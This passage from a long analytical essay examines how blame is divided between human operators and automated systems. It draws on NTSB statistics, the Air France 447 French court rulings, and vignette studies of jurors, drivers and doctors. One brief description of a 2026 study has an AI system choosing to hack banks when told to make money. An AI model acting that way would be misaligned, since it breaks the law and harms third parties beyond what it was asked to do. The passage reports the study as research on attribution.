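All the changes that the newspaper described favoured Boeing, although it may have picked the most striking ones. This evidence does not fully support the NL Times headline *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020). Annex 13 entitles the country where an aircraft was designed to comment on a draft, and the NTSB official who led the team said that commenting jointly with Boeing was not unusual. The Board printed the comments in an appendix, and told The New York Times that it alone had decided not to publish Dekker's study. It kept its main criticism of Boeing but softened the language. The evidence does show that a manufacturer with expert staff and official allies could shift the emphasis of a report, while the three dead pilots had no comparable team to argue for them.

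The Board published Dekker's study the day after the story appeared, according to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. By then the study was more than ten years old, and two MAX aircraft had crashed, each after a single sensor failed.

### Counting causes across many reports

One case can't establish a general tendency. Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow tested for one in all 114 major accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. Each separately sorted every stated cause and contributing factor into categories. "Individuals" covered operators and maintenance staff, "organisations" covered companies and regulators, and "equipment" included design. The table gives both results where they differed.

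| | Aviation (30 reports) | All transport (114 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes attributed to individuals | 42–43% | 31–32% |
| Causes attributed to organisations | 44–47% | 49–50% |
| Causes attributed to equipment | 12–15% | 16–17% |
| Reports citing individuals but no organisation | 9 | 15–16 |
| Reports citing organisations but no individual | 7–8 | 33–40 |

Holloway and Johnson concluded that the NTSB does not blame most major accidents on human error and that it keeps investigating after it has found a culprit. In *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports*, they call the NTSB's supposed bias toward blaming human error a myth.

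Their figures refute the crude version of the charge, but the case is weakest for aviation, where nine of the 30 reports (30 per cent) named individuals and no organisation, compared with about 8 per cent of the reports on other kinds of transport. The categories also don't compare the operator with the designer, which is the comparison that matters most for a moral crumple zone. A report that faults an airline's training counts as looking beyond the crew, even if nobody questioned the cockpit's design. Equipment of every kind accounted for at most 15 per cent of the aviation causes. That could mean that airliners are well designed or that investigators seldom pursue design. A count of findings can't show which, because there is no independent list of the true causes to compare it with.

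The familiar claim that human error is behind most air accidents is compatible with these numbers. The *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a method for classifying crew errors, starts from the estimate that human error has a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. Holloway and Johnson found at least one individual cause in 70 to 73 per cent of their aviation reports. ThePrint's *67% aircraft accident reports cite pilot action* (2025) found pilots' actions cited in at least two-thirds of 68 Indian reports. Human error is therefore involved in most accidents, but this is easily restated as a claim that it caused most of them.

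Holloway and Johnson (2004) found in *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports* that management and regulation were more likely to appear as contributory causes than as primary ones. The difference was larger in their later study of 27 Canadian reports, where company management made up about 1 per cent of the main causes and 27 per cent of the contributory ones. Human error made up 56 per cent of the main causes by one researcher's count and 75 per cent by the other's, but 22 and 28 per cent of the contributory factors, respectively.

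Canadian accident reports don't rank causes, so Johnson and Holloway ranked them using their own judgment, as ordinary readers might. Although both safety researchers doubted that investigators blame operators, they mostly put the crew first. Two readers prove little, but their rankings suggest that some of the tendency to blame the crew comes from readers.

The share of individual error also varies by place and period. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, Johnson and Holloway attribute Canada's higher share to the many accidents there involving private pilots and small aircraft. Their preliminary US figures showed operator error declining between 1976–84 and 1996–2004, then rising by 2006.

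### Why investigators still name the crew

Accidents caused only by mechanical failure have become much rarer over several decades, while those involving human error have declined more slowly. The developers of HFACS concluded that investigators should study human error more closely. Dekker, by contrast, calls the idea that human error causes accidents the "old view" in *The Field Guide* (2017). Both positions still require a detailed look at what the crew did. A slide used by Sumwalt, who later chaired the NTSB, describes the discovery of human error as "the starting point of the investigation".

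The Dutch Safety Board's investigation of the Amsterdam crash led to a recommendation on pilot training because it examined the pilots' response as well as the altimeter. The first officer, fresh from training on the 737, reacted to the stick shaker at once. The captain may not have practised stall recovery for years, because European rules required that training only when a pilot qualified on a new type. The Board recommended that airlines make it part of regular training.

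Investigators can name a crew's errors without making them the main cause. In January 2025 an Army helicopter flying above its permitted height collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter crew had told the controller they could see the jet. According to CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the NTSB's probable cause cites the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and ignoring recommendations to reduce the risk. It also cites the Army for failing to train pilots on how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

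The NTSB placed more blame on the operators in a 2026 investigation of automated driving. In two crashes in 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the system braked. One driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen, and the other was drunk and using a phone. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the NTSB named the drivers' failures as the primary causes and the system's failures as contributing causes.

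That ranking is easy to defend for the drunk driver but less obvious for the distracted one, because BlueCruise makes the driver a supervisor and still assumes, now with a camera monitoring the driver, that the supervisor will be ready. The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring system had missed glances away from the road. AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* describes a Ford commercial that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed at the hearing, in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

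Ford pointed out in response that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. By that standard, only the drivers had failed. Elish made the same point about pilots and certified autopilots. Future investigators of such crashes may also have less evidence about the machine than airline investigators do, because no federal rule requires these driving systems to record data in a crash.

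## What experiments show about blaming people and machines

Real accidents are a poor test of whether people blame operators too much, because nobody can rerun one with a machine in place of the pilot. Psychologists instead write short descriptions of an accident, called vignettes, change a detail between versions, and compare how readers assign blame.

Readers who blame the human more than the machine are biased only if the human deserves less blame than they assign. To show this, a study needs a standard for how much blame the human deserves, and few of these studies have one.

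### Crashes in shared-control cars

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver, who steered, and a backup driver, who was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every version. In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, so only the backup made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both made mistakes.

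In the first study, 786 Americans on an online work platform rated each driver from 0 to 100, once for blame and once for causing the death. The two ratings hardly differed, so the researchers combined them. The averages below come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work.

| What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
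| Human on a safe course, machine swerves | 19 | 84 |
| Machine on a safe course, human swerves | 87 | 16 |
| Human heads for the pedestrian, machine does nothing | 78 | 53 |
| Machine heads for the pedestrian, human does nothing | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine, by 16 to 24 points.

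The gap comes from leniency towards the machine. When a machine filled both roles and made both mistakes, it scored about 68. When it shared the car with a person, its score was 11 to 15 points lower. Humans scored about as high alongside a machine as they did in a car with two human drivers, where each scored about 74. The person's presence protected the machine, which is close to what Elish's metaphor implies. Readers rated the person and the machine about equally competent, so the leniency did not come from thinking the machine less capable.

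The effect was much smaller in the best sample, a nationally representative group of 2,000 Americans, who scored the human only 2.6 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale. The gap had been about 17 points in the first two studies and 11 in a fourth, which presented the crash as a newspaper article to 375 people. The larger study repeated that fourth one. Its 2.6-point difference was still statistically significant, and the human scored higher in 33 of 40 demographic groups. Awad and Levine concluded that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both driver and car had failed, and that federal safety rules might have to make up for it, but such a small gap is weak support for the prediction about juries.

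The people in these vignettes also had as much chance to swerve as the machine did, so the study tests whether readers favour machines, but not whether they blame people for things outside their control.

### Drivers who were slow to take over

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing limited control. The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and told its driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so and crashed.

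In one version the driver was watching the road. In the others the driver was choosing a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, wondering what to have for dinner, or daydreaming about a holiday. Readers rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were.

Readers rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and less able to avoid the crash. But they did not assign significantly less responsibility to drivers who seemed less able to act. The margin of error allows for only a small effect, in which a driver who seemed 10 points less able might have got about two points less responsibility. In the study's statistical model, the car's responsibility score was 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was 56 points below the driver's.

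These readers have a reasonable defence. A driver who chooses to read the news has caused their own slow reaction, and deserves blame for that choice even if the crash was unavoidable by the time the car signalled them to take over. Many readers reasoned this way, writing that the driver had agreed to supervise the car or should have known what the manual required.

The defence is weaker for the daydreaming drivers, because people don't decide to let their minds wander, and supervising automation for long spells makes mind-wandering more likely. Readers blamed those drivers about as much as the ones who had chosen a distraction. The vignettes did not mention the research on attention, so Beckers and colleagues could not say whether knowing about it would have changed readers' judgements. The readers' median age was 25, and more than half of the 250 recruits had never driven a partially automated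 car.

People who might have to supervise such vehicles seem to share this view. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances that drove themselves, with no need for the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on an ordinary journey, 21 of the 34 held the crew most responsible and eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. For a crash on an emergency call, the figures were 19 and nine. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 per cent of the responsibility, even though an ambulance crew may be busy treating a patient. One respondent would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The sample, from a single fire station, is too small to represent the profession.

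### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments seem to show the reverse. Li and colleagues, cited by Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for crashes caused by autonomous vehicles than for those caused by human drivers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

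Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compare different things. Li compares a crash involving a human driver with one involving an autonomous vehicle, while Awad and Levine compare two parties to the same crash. People could judge a carmaker more harshly than they would have judged a human driver, but less harshly than the person sitting in its car.

Blame also depends on whether the person could have stepped in. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the occupant had no means of overriding it. A steering wheel seems to be enough for people to blame the driver, even if the driver has no realistic chance of using it in time.

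Blame can depend more on what the human and the machine each do than on which of them is human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers swapped the roles. In one version, an AI system told a person to make money, and the person decided to do it by hacking banks. In the other, the person gave the instruction and the AI chose to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. Some of what looks like prejudice against humans may therefore come from their roles in the vignettes.

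Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, removed that difference. About 1,800 participants across four studies were given a story about a bank employee who handled loan applications with a teammate, either another person or an AI system doing the same work. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two was at fault. Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI.

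This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the last study, they gave themselves 56 points when they had worked with an AI and 45 when they had worked with a person. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having less freedom to choose, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. That is a reasonable guess about most workplaces, but these vignettes did not put the human in charge. The researchers did not preregister their predictions, and all four studies concerned bank loans, so the result needs repeating in other settings.

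Blaming the machine may not help the people involved, since a court can't order software to pay. To study where that blame goes, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI a share.

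The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than to the company. The range is wide because different ways of calculating the shift give different results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this "blame leakage" happens, but it does not reliably show how often.

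### Mock jurors and doctors who use AI

Medicine has the most detailed experiments on professionals, because many doctors already work with AI and malpractice cases are familiar to the public. In a study in the journal *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 laypeople decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, compared with nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

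In that last version, the AI's correct answer became evidence against the human, who was not taking the blame for a machine's failure. Jurors are entitled to count an ignored warning against a doctor, but its weight depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If the AI flags many healthy scans, a careful radiologist has to reject most of its warnings.

Information about the AI's errors did affect the jurors' judgments. In the version where both had missed the bleed, some participants were told how often the AI is wrong when it reports a scan as clear. A third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people otherwise assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

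The same group then varied the radiologist's routine. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* summarises the 2026 experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions of the case. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unknown whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the problem.

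Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra scans and anxiety as a result.

A second group of experiments covers treatment decisions. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and kept the roughly 1,350 who passed their checks. In each scenario, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

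*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than lay jurors. Higher scores mean a more reasonable decision.

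| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Larger dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave the lowest score to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and so departed from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting that advice gave the doctor little or no protection. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in the earlier American sample to 0.71 in the later one. Americans may have become less impressed by AI since 2020, though the samples also came from different survey companies.

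The doctors in the vignettes chose freely, so they were not moral crumple zones, but the results also bear on anyone whose job is to overrule a machine when it is wrong. A malpractice jury hears only about decisions that ended in harm, not about the times a doctor was right to overrule the AI. If jurors penalise wrongly overruling a machine more than wrongly following it, a cautious supervisor has a reason to follow it.

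### How much the operator contributed

None of these experiments measured how much the human actually contributed. The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model is meant to measure this for people who act on a machine's advice. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied it to a cheese factory.

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Let Y be what the machine indicates and X what the operator does. H(X) is the uncertainty about the operator's action before anyone knows what the machine indicated. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The operator's responsibility is the ratio of the two:

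Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

Suppose an alarm tells an operator to stop a pump half the time, and the operator always obeys. The operator then stops the pump half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows what the alarm indicated can predict the action perfectly, so H(X|Y) and the operator's responsibility are both 0.

If the operator goes against the alarm one time in ten, whether or not it is sounding, H(X) is still 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The operator's responsibility is therefore 0.47. It would be 0.08 if the operator went against the alarm one time in a hundred, and 1 if the operator ignored it completely.

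As the example shows, the score measures a share of the uncertainty, not of the decisions. It also doesn't measure whether the operator's departures were wise, so someone who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would score 1. The model avoids this in practice by calculating what a rational operator would do, given the costs and the quality of the information.

At the cheese factory, a sensor in each of 30 milk tanks signals when the tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors wrongly reports a tank as empty. Since each tank empties almost five times a day, an alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank held milk about 90 per cent of the time. This is too unreliable to overrule the sensor, because after an alert there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the tank is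 empty even when the operator believes it still has milk in it.

Walking over to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a tank with milk in it costs 5,040. At those odds, checking costs an average of about 748 shekels per alert and flushing about 11, even for the doubtful operator. A rational operator therefore always flushes, so the sensor determines the action and the operator's responsibility is zero.

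Douer and colleagues then described an accident to five people at the factory, each with a different job. An operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought this operator had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and a production worker all put the operator's responsibility at or near 100 per cent.

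Five people are far too few to measure a general bias, and the four critics' objection was reasonable. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so a call would probably have saved the milk. But the factory gets about 144 alerts a day, and the operator could not know which one needed a call. The critics were judging one alert with hindsight, while the model evaluates a policy for all of them.

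In an earlier laboratory experiment by the ResQu researchers, people similarly attributed more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did too, giving an employee with an AI teammate 64 points when the employee was someone else and 56 when they imagined being that employee.

The model is of little use in analyzing an emergency such as Air France 447. The original version, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), assumes that conditions stay the same and that the abilities of the human and the machine are fully known. It leaves out timing and measures only causal influence, not what a pilot was able to understand.

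### What vignettes can't show about juries

Participants in these studies read a short scenario alone and answer at once, whereas real jurors listen to witnesses and opposing lawyers for days or weeks and then have to agree on a verdict. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no expert testimony, which would normally come from both sides. The results are also hard to check against real verdicts, since most malpractice cases settle out of court.

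Participants' ratings also differ in form from a jury's verdict. On separate scales, a participant can give the driver 73 points and the car 57, but a civil jury may have to divide 100 per cent of the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, as a Florida jury did with a driver and Tesla in 2025. A difference in average ratings can't be converted into such a division or into damages.

A vignette experiment can also change too many things at once. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used a fictional legal decision and varied what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene. Because all three changed together, the researchers could not tell which of them affected people's judgments. A study of the moral crumple zone would need to measure the effects of authority and the chance to intervene separately.

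The limited evidence from real juries doesn't always match the experiments. Valerie Hans, whose research Nguyen and colleagues summarise, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. That counts against the prediction that juries would be lenient with carmakers. Jurors were also suspicious of injured people who sued, which could hurt an operator who sues.

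Best and Donohue compared real verdicts under two American rules. Juries were less likely to put a victim's share of the fault above 50 per cent in states where victims who are mostly at fault receive nothing than in states where victims always receive something. Nguyen and colleagues explained rules of this kind to mock jurors and showed them how much each party would receive or pay, but the participants rarely moved a share across the threshold. The results may differ because the states that Best and Donohue compared also differ in other ways, or because real jurors care more about their percentages when these decide whether someone is actually paid.

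## How the French courts treated the pilots' mistakes

A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, rather than dividing fault between the parties as a civil jury does. After the Air France 447 crash, the defendants were Airbus and Air France, since the pilots had died, and both companies blamed pilot error. For years French judges disagreed about whether the pilots' mistakes freed the companies from criminal responsibility. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023, and an appeal court convicted both in 2026.

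### The French test for a company

French law usually punishes only people who meant to commit an offence, but involuntary manslaughter is an exception. Under the Code pénal's *Article 121-3* (2017), a person can be guilty of negligence if they fail to take the care that is normal for their role and abilities.

Since a reform in July 2000, French law has treated individuals differently depending on whether they caused harm directly or indirectly. Ordinary negligence is enough to convict someone who directly caused a death. Someone who contributed indirectly can be convicted only if they deliberately broke a safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk that the person could not have been unaware of. This mostly protects decision-makers, such as elected officials and managers. It also makes the person at the controls easier to convict than someone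 who made a bad decision about equipment or training years earlier.

Companies and public bodies don't get this protection. In a case from Nice, the Cour de cassation (2010), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld the conviction of a hospital whose ordinary negligence had indirectly caused a death. A 35-year-old woman had come to the emergency department after a fall and died two days later of bleeding and trapped air in her chest. Only junior doctors looked after her, because the department had let its senior doctor leave for health reasons without replacing him, against the hospital's own rules. The hospital objected that one of them should have called another senior doctor who was nearby, but it still had to pay its fine of 20,000 euros. The appeal court had also convicted one of the junior doctors, whose mistake did not free the hospital from liability for leaving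 the junior doctors without support.

The link between the fault and the death can be indirect, but it must be certain. A probable link isn't enough, however bad the negligence. Judges must also identify which of the company's governing bodies or representatives committed the fault, as the Cour de cassation (2017) held in a later case.

Airbus argued that the pilots' handling of the aircraft broke the causal chain. This defence frees an earlier wrongdoer from responsibility when a later act was the real cause.

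### The 2019 dismissal

In France, investigating judges gather the evidence in serious cases and decide whether to order a trial. The two judges in this case dismissed it in an order dated 29 August 2019. They called the crew's loss of control the "direct cause" and noted that other crews had kept control in similar situations, according to *French judges drop charges against Air France over 2009 crash, blame pilots* (Louet, Jarry and Lough, 2019).

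The judges also had to consider whether the companies had led the pilots into error. *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Philippin, 2019), an investigation for the French news site Mediapart, shows that they relied heavily on regulators' approval. European rules graded the loss of all speed readings "hazardous", and Airbus had accepted this grade in 2001, when it required airlines to replace an earlier type of probe. It later persuaded the European regulator to lower the grade to "major" by citing the pilots' procedures and training. Because the regulator had agreed, the judges found no criminal fault by Airbus. They cleared Air France partly because it had trained its pilots in Airbus's procedure, which the regulator had also approved.

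A regulator's approval is weak evidence of a manufacturer's care when the regulator depends on the manufacturer's analysis. The regulator's director, Patrick Goudou, told investigators that Airbus analysed incidents itself and explained its findings to the regulator, and that they then decided together what to do. He could not remember the regulator ever rejecting a grade that Airbus had chosen. A lawyer for the pilots' union SNPL said the judges' reasoning was unacceptable because in practice it left Airbus accountable to nobody.

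The pilots' training had justified the lower grade before the crash. The judges later held that training against the crew, pointing out that the pilots had practised the procedure but had not used it, even though one of them said aloud that they had lost the speeds. But the first panel of court-appointed experts, like the BEA, had found that crews in earlier incidents had not used it either. Airbus had also acknowledged in its safety magazine in December 2007 that unreliable speed readings are not always obvious and that contradictory displays can confuse a crew.

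The experts' opinions had also shifted in the companies' favour. The first panel wrote in June 2012 that the danger of iced probes had been underestimated before the crash, but in March 2013 it wrote that the incidents before the crash had not revealed a dangerous situation. A second panel changed its definition of an indirect cause after the parties commented on its draft. The draft defined indirect causes as factors that might have led the crew to lose control without being able to regain it, while the final version of October 2018 defined them as factors that might be linked to the inappropriate actions by which the crew had lost the aircraft. With the new definition, the panel assumed that the crew's actions had caused the crash, which was a large part of what the judges had to decide.

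An investigating judge had dismissed an earlier French case on much the same grounds. A West Caribbean airliner crashed in 2005, killing 152 people from Martinique, and the judge found no certain link between the airline's failings and the crew's mistakes. The families later got the investigation reopened.

### The 2023 acquittal

Paris prosecutors had wanted to try Air France but not Airbus. They and the families appealed against the dismissal, and on 12 May 2021 the Paris appeal court ordered both companies to stand trial, as the general prosecutor had requested, according to DW's *Air France, Airbus face trial over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2021). A lawyer for the families, quoted in Bloomberg's *Airbus, Air France May Face Manslaughter Trial Over Brazil Crash* (2021), said the court's main reasons were that Airbus had underestimated the trouble with its speed instruments and that Air France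 had not trained its crews properly. The companies failed to overturn the order that August, according to Airgways' *Justicia* (2021).

The trial ran from October to December 2022, and at its end prosecutors said it was "impossible" to convict. On 17 April 2023 the court acquitted both companies, although it found them negligent. Lec'hvien (2023), in *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, counts four failings by Airbus and two by Air France. Airbus had not replaced the probe models that seemed to freeze most often, and had withheld information from airlines. Air France had done a poor job of circulating a note about the probes to its pilots. Philippin describes that note as a simple sheet left in pilots' pigeonholes, without a reminder of the procedure to follow.

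The trial court also criticised a cockpit display that gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft automatically sent to engineers on the ground, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). But judge Sylvie Daunis said that a "probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense". AIN's *Court Acquits Airbus, Air France in AF447 Manslaughter Trial* (2023) attributes the acquittal to the lack of any "direct connection" between the companies' conduct and the crash. That is a little misleading, because an indirect connection would have been enough if the court had been certain of it.

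The court still held both companies responsible under civil law. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, complained that the court had found the companies responsible but not guilty.

### The six faults

The general prosecutor's office appealed ten days after the acquittal. The appeal hearing ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, and this time the prosecution asked for the maximum fine, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

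The court set out six faults in a summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* ("The faults established"):

| Company | Fault | Consequence, in the court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No general cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure within its first seconds | The crew lacked information that would have let them react properly |
| Airbus | No "Stall Recovery" procedure before the accident | The crew lacked a way out of a stall that was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
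| Airbus | Keeping the failure graded "major" instead of "hazardous" | The regulator could not order changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft kept flying |
| Airbus | Silence and delay in informing airlines | Airlines put off essential decisions about training |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The crew could not respond to the situation they met |
| Air France | Poor use of crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots did not get information they needed to handle the failure |

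The court thought Airbus should have added the cockpit message as soon as the first incidents involving all three probes occurred. The BEA had similarly criticized the cockpit messages in 2012.

In 2019, the investigating judges treated the regulator's acceptance of Airbus's hazard grade as a reason to clear the company. The appeal court instead held that by grading the failure too low, Airbus had prevented the regulator from acting. On this view, a manufacturer can't defend itself by citing a regulator's decision that was based on the manufacturer's own underestimate.

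Unlike the trial court, the appeal court did not list the failure to replace the probes as a separate fault. That avoided a difficult technical dispute over whether a rival manufacturer's probes would have iced up too. The investigating judges had concluded that they would, but relied on wind tunnel tests that Airbus had carried out while it was under investigation. Apart from the possible grounding of the aircraft, the six faults the court listed concern what Airbus told the airlines and what the pilots knew or had learned to do.

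### Why the pilots did not break the chain

Because the companies' faults were of this kind, the pilots' mistakes could not easily break the causal chain. Airbus argued that the mistakes were a new event that came between its conduct and the crash. The appeal court treated them as the means by which the companies' negligence led to the deaths. If a company fails to prepare pilots for a stall at high altitude, they are likely to mishandle one, so their mishandling is a poor defence for that company.

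The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked the chain of causes that the pilots' actions were part of, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). She said the crash resulted from a "dynamic process" in which the companies' faults had accumulated over a long time. In its summary, the court added that the defence's argument did not hold up against the evidence.

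This reasoning covers only mistakes that better information or training might have prevented. If a pilot recognised the stall, knew the remedy and ignored it, the argument that he broke the chain of causation would be much stronger. Nobody has shown that the Air France pilots did this.

### How certain the link was

It is easier to show that the pilots did not break the chain of causation than to show that each company fault was certainly part of it. A message about the probes might not have stopped the flying pilot from pulling back on his stick, since the climb continued even after his colleague said they had lost the speed readings. A better stall procedure helps only a crew who realise they are stalling, or who follow the stall warning without needing to understand it.

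Both courts accepted that the companies had been negligent, and they disagreed mostly about the causal link between that negligence and the deaths. The appeal court found that each fault had contributed, indirectly but certainly, to "creating the situation" that made the deaths possible. The trial court appears to have wanted something closer to proof that the deaths would not have happened without the faults. That is harder to prove, because it is much easier to be sure that poor training helped to leave a crew confused than to be sure that good training would have saved them.

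The idea of accumulated faults helps the prosecution less than it may seem to. If each of the six faults independently had an even chance of making the difference, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 in 64, or about 98 per cent. But the court found that every one of them had contributed, and adding more faults to the list does not make it more certain that any particular one did. The faults aren't independent either, since a pilot too startled to absorb a new message might also have been too startled to use new training.

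### The ruling and the BEA report

The appeal court went further in defending the pilots than it needed to in order to convict the companies. It called the companies "solely and entirely responsible for the crash", according to an AFP report in Gulf News. Madec said that the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them". The court found them insufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure", though it did not rule out that they had made errors.

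The BEA's summary of the accident, by contrast, was mostly about the crew. The summary and the ruling differ partly because the BEA was not deciding who was liable. The ruling is closer to the BEA's full report than to its summary, since the full report documented many of the weaknesses in training and cockpit design that a court could later rely on.

The conflict is sharpest over the flying pilot's long pull on the stick. The BEA could not fully explain it, and 13 other crews with iced probes had stayed within their aircraft's safe limits. Madec's remark that nothing can be held against the pilots is defensible as a judgment about moral blame. The claim that the companies were "solely" responsible is harder to defend if that means the crew's actions were not among the causes. The court could have convicted both companies and still said plainly that the pilot had flown the aircraft into a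 stall. In the Nice case, the courts found fault with both the hospital and a junior doctor.

The pilots' union, SNPL, was more careful, although it had joined the case as a civil party and had an obvious interest in defending the crew. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), it said only that the accident could not be reduced to "an isolated human error", which leaves room for the pilots' mistakes among the causes. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the main French association of victims' families, told Reuters that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated".

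### The companies' reply

Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the ruling, that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' submissions. This is accurate for the earlier stages, but Airbus left out that prosecutors had asked for a conviction on appeal. Simon Ndiaye, a lawyer for Airbus, said the decision had nothing to do with justice, law or safety.

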